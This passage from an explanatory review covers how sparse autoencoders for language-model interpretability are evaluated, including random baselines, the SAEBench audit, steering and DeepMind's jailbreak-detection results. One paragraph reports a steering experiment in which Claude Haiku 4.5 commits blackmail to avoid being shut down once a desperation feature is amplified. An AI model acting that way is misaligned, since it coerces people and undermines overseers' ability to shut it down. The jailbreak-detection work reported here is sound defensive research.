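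Karvonen and colleagues argued against combining the eight metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and hide such trade-offs. They suggested an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across tasks.

### Dominant features

A single metric can also hide differences between features in the same SAE. The sort eval draws features at random, so each has the same influence on the average, even though some contribute much more to the reconstructed activations. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) called a feature's share of the total activation its dominance. Across more than 600 SAEs with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input.

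They tested interpretability by giving a language model a feature's description and three texts that activated it to a low, medium and high degree. The model had to put the texts in the right order, which random guessing would achieve one time in six. For the most dominant quarter of features it succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small on average and varies by design:

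| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 72.3% |
| Vanilla | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% |

TopK beats vanilla by 1.7 points averaged over all four quarters, but vanilla leads by 1.3 among the dominant features alone. Neither difference is large enough to settle which design is better, especially as the SAEs were not all equally sparse, but a ranking can evidently depend on which features count most. Anthropic's weighted contrastive score does not solve this problem, because it divides each activation by that feature's own maximum. A minor feature at full strength therefore counts as much as a dominant one.

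### Turn-averaged SAEs

In June 2026, Anthropic described a comparison in which the winner depended on the question the judge had to answer. An ordinary SAE activates a set of features for every token, so a long conversation can yield millions of activations to read. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead averaged the model's activations over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE on the averages. Averaging removes much of the detail about individual words and keeps what is common across the turn.

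In one example, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge both kinds of SAE. To measure discrimination, the team gave the model descriptions of a turn's active features and asked which of ten turns they came from. It answered correctly 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. To measure coverage, the team asked the model which set of features described the turn more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. An unusual word can identify a turn while revealing little about its tone, purpose or accuracy.

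The full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), shows how much such scores depend on the procedure. The 95% came from ranking ordinary features by their highest activation on any token in the turn. Ranking them by total activation lowered the score to 87%, still higher than the turn-averaged SAE's.

The coverage result also depended on how the researchers prompted the judge. When they supplied the beginning of its answer, a common way to control the format, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged features in 49.1% of all comparisons, which is no better than chance. Without the supplied opening, it chose them 83.1% of the time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, choosing them 82.7% of the time with the opening and 62.7% without it. Der and colleagues also ran a check without a judge, measuring the similarity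 between feature descriptions and a summary of each turn. The turn-averaged features again scored highest, though a language model had written both the descriptions and the summaries.

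## Whether good scores show real and useful features, 2025 to 2026

A judge can often predict where a feature will fire even if the language model never learned that feature and doesn't use it. For example, a feature that fires on the word "coffee" is easy to describe and should score well on most interpretability tests. But the word is already in the input, so a high score is weak evidence about what the model learned in training. From 2025, several groups tested whether common SAE scores depend on learned features, and whether SAEs with better scores are more useful. None of these studies ran Anthropic's contrastive eval or sort eval. They used related measures, often the older kind of automated interpretability that relies on a written explanation, so any conclusion about Anthropic's two tests is an inference.

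Some of the studies use a random baseline, which means replacing a trained part of the system with random numbers and repeating the evaluation to see how much of the score remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares misleading interpretability results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant brain responses. A standard statistical correction removes that error. Interpretability has harder cases, where a result is well above chance but not well above the result from a random network. On Anthropic's tests, too, an SAE trained on a random network might score well above the 50% expected from guessing.

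### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What remains of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | The vectors that represent each token at input and output |
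| Re-randomized throughout | Only the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Step 0 | Nothing; these are the random weights from before training |
| Noise control | All the weights, but each token enters as fresh random noise |

In the noise control, the same word gets a different vector each time it appears, so there is no consistent link between words and activations for the SAE to find.

For each SAE, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were those where the feature was active. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. On the 70-million-parameter model, the randomized versions scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding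 that automated interpretability separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A simpler measurement did reveal a difference between trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues took the texts that most strongly activated a feature and calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares, $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, is zero if the feature fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models it tended to stay low, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

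Random networks can produce such features because they preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose an input vector is a mixture of a few active concepts, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Here $\mathbf{z}$ lists how active each concept is, the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

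$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, passing data through a random two-layer network sometimes made the data look even sparser. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in language models.

The scores were accurate. A "coffee" feature in a random network does fire on "coffee", so a judge who predicts this is correct. But a high average score does not show that training produced the features. Heap and colleagues called the standard metrics "useful but insufficient" and did not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. A feature for sarcasm, which has to fire on passages with few words in common, is much harder to explain as structure retained from the input.

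Anthropic's tests may share this weakness. The sentences in a contrastive pair can differ by a single word, with "taste" in one and "warmth" in the other, so a single-word feature could get a perfect score. In the sort eval, features for two unrelated words would be easy to tell apart. Running both tests on a randomized model would show the baseline score.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and instead fixed parts of the SAE at random values. If a metric rewards learned features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat these restricted versions. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, the results were:

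| SAE | What stays random | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | Each feature's direction | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Each feature's direction, which can turn by up to 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | The pattern that makes each feature fire, except its threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

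Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature. Causal editing is the RAVEL test from SAEBench.

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that their baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baseline against 0.90 for the trained SAE), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these scores came from two different baselines. The Frozen Decoder got the probing score but did poorly on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder got the interpretability and editing scores but was further behind on probing. Across two model families, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

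The editing score also has a high baseline. It averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing could score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is only slightly above that baseline. At a later layer of Gemma, the scores barely differed, with every SAE, including the fully trained ones, between 0.49 and 0.51.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder did best overall, but it is far from random. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point $\mathbf{r}$ can still take the form

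$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely among directions at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. The feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of about 0.31. Editing then fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so much of the performance survived with less freedom.

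The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for interpretability because the judge predicts when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. Both decoder baselines train the encoder freely. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Anthropic's two tests also depend on when features fire, so this result gives some reason to expect them to distinguish a trained SAE from one with a random encoder.

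The group's experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence against using reconstruction as a guide. They created activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. On Gemma, however, frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as frozen versions of the other designs, so TopK's advantage may be specific to the artificial data.

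Korznikov and colleagues described their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They suggested that developers of new SAEs report how far their designs beat the frozen versions.

### The audit of SAEBench

In May 2026, David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, examined six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* By his criteria, a good metric agrees with the truth where it is known, and its score improves as an SAE trains. Rerunning the test with a different random seed should barely change the score. Score differences between SAEs should be larger than the metric's noise, and the SAEs' ranking should stay consistent when minor settings change.

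Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma SAE, tracked other SAEs during training, and compared 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The table shows selected settings of each metric, and its third column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
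| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | Most reliable metric |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | Tracks known features but can reach its ceiling early |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable on artificial data |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable on artificial data |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.174 | 0.031 | Fails |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.094 | 0.083 | Fails |

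With 500 features switched off, scores on the two failing tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fell as SAEs trained. Even with the standard setting of ten features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At that setting, targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation ($-0.03$) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

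Because of these failures, the Matryoshka design's large lead on spurious correlation removal in SAEBench is now weak evidence about SAE quality, as are the vanilla SAE's poor results on the two failing tests. The failures do not affect the results on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, or on RAVEL.

Automated interpretability had fairly low noise, but nobody could check whether it tracked the true features, because artificial features have no text for a judge to read. It also could not reliably separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for these similar ones. This supports Anthropic's caution in August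 2024 about small differences among the newer designs.

### Scores that use human labels

Human labels offer another way to check features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs on image models, using photographs that people had already labeled with attributes such as a bird's breast pattern. For each attribute, the paper's MATCHScore procedure selects up to three features that together fire on the labeled images and few others, adding a feature only if doing so improves the match. The score combines the share of the features' activations that fall on labeled images with the share of labeled images that activate them.

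A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, perhaps because spotted birds often appear against the same background. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute while keeping the rest of the picture the same. If a solid breast becomes spotted, the "spotted" features should switch on and the "solid" ones should switch off. The TAPAScore is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

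where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matched features are active. In an invented example, if the added attribute's features switch on in 40% of pairs and the removed attribute's switch off in 30%, the score is $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$.

Both scores dropped clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics did not pass this test consistently, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. But an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than the ones Heap and Korznikov used. Google DeepMind had also separated trained from untrained SAEs on text in 2024, using automated interpretability. Klotz and colleagues did not randomize the image model, so their result does not show that the new scores detect what the model itself learned.

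The best dictionary size sometimes depended on which score was used. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, matching mostly improved as dictionaries grew, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The researchers recommended moderate sizes. Both scores require labels, so they cannot be used to assess a feature for a concept that nobody has labeled.

### Interpretability and steering

A real feature may still have little practical use. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested one use, steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output. They trained 90 SAEs across five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models, and used SAEBench's automated interpretability test to score each SAE. For steering, a judge gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well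 it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one poor rating lowers it sharply.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering, Kendall's $\tau_b$, was 0.298. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, since $(1+0.298)/2 = 0.649$. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for sparse SAEs with an L0 near 50. It was slightly negative at an L0 above 500, though not significantly so.

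Wang and colleagues then selected features that strongly changed how confident the model was about its next token. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. Interpretability had almost no correlation ($-0.069$) with the percentage improvement in steering score. They concluded that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features, but this goes beyond the test, which does not show which SAEs had the best features after selection. An SAE that steers badly at first can improve by a large percentage and still score lower than others.

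In Anthropic's May 2026 experiment, Claude ranked similar-looking features by their likely effect on an answer. Its score, where lower is better, barely improved from 0.457 to 0.446 when it also saw the words that each feature directly makes more likely. The score improved to 0.355 when Claude was also shown the later features that each one connects to, which suggests that information about these connections might help.

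The team also compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, but it normally refused. Strengthening one feature made it commit blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. That feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, and the team called the work preliminary.

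### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al.) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would put less effort into SAE research. The team had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to generalize well, because it would have fewer chances to learn misleading cues.

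Instead, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature did worse, though it sometimes came close after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Classifiers with five or more features were almost perfect on familiar data but transferred less well than the linear probe. The team concluded that its SAEs had not found the concept this task required, either because they had failed to learn it or because the model does not represent harmful intent as one basic concept.

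SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. One feature that separated harmful from harmless requests was responding to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this cue and others before training the classifiers, so the linear probe benefited from what the SAE had revealed.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the comments that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize much better than a linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. The DeepMind team had themselves become less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe. One member replied that the decision also reflected failures on other tasks and known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity. He wrote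 that if linear probes work on a task people care about and SAEs do not, that still counts against SAEs.

Marks was more interested in cases where researchers lack the labels needed to train a probe. For example, a person could remove gender from a classifier of professions, as in SAEBench's test, by reading the SAE's features instead of using data labeled by gender. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, and another commenter doubted that such labels would often be unavailable in practice.

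### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile these results. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance. This puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because their features contain no more information than the activations they come from, while a supervised method can be trained directly on the named concept. SAEs should be more useful when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts, such as the qualities of a headline that predict how many people will click on it. A linear probe can only test a quality that someone has already suggested.

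On this view, SAEs may still be useful even if they lose to a probe at detecting harmful requests. The DeepMind team partly agreed, since it still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior. Interpretability scores also matter more for discovery than for detection, because a person has to understand a feature before learning anything from it. The objection from random models matters to a researcher studying what a model has learned, who needs to know whether a feature comes from the text or from the model's training. It may not matter to someone looking for patterns in headlines.

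Methods used for discovery also need to be compared with alternatives. The DeepMind researchers noted that others had found misleading cues in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Marks gave a similar example from an auditing exercise, in which searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.
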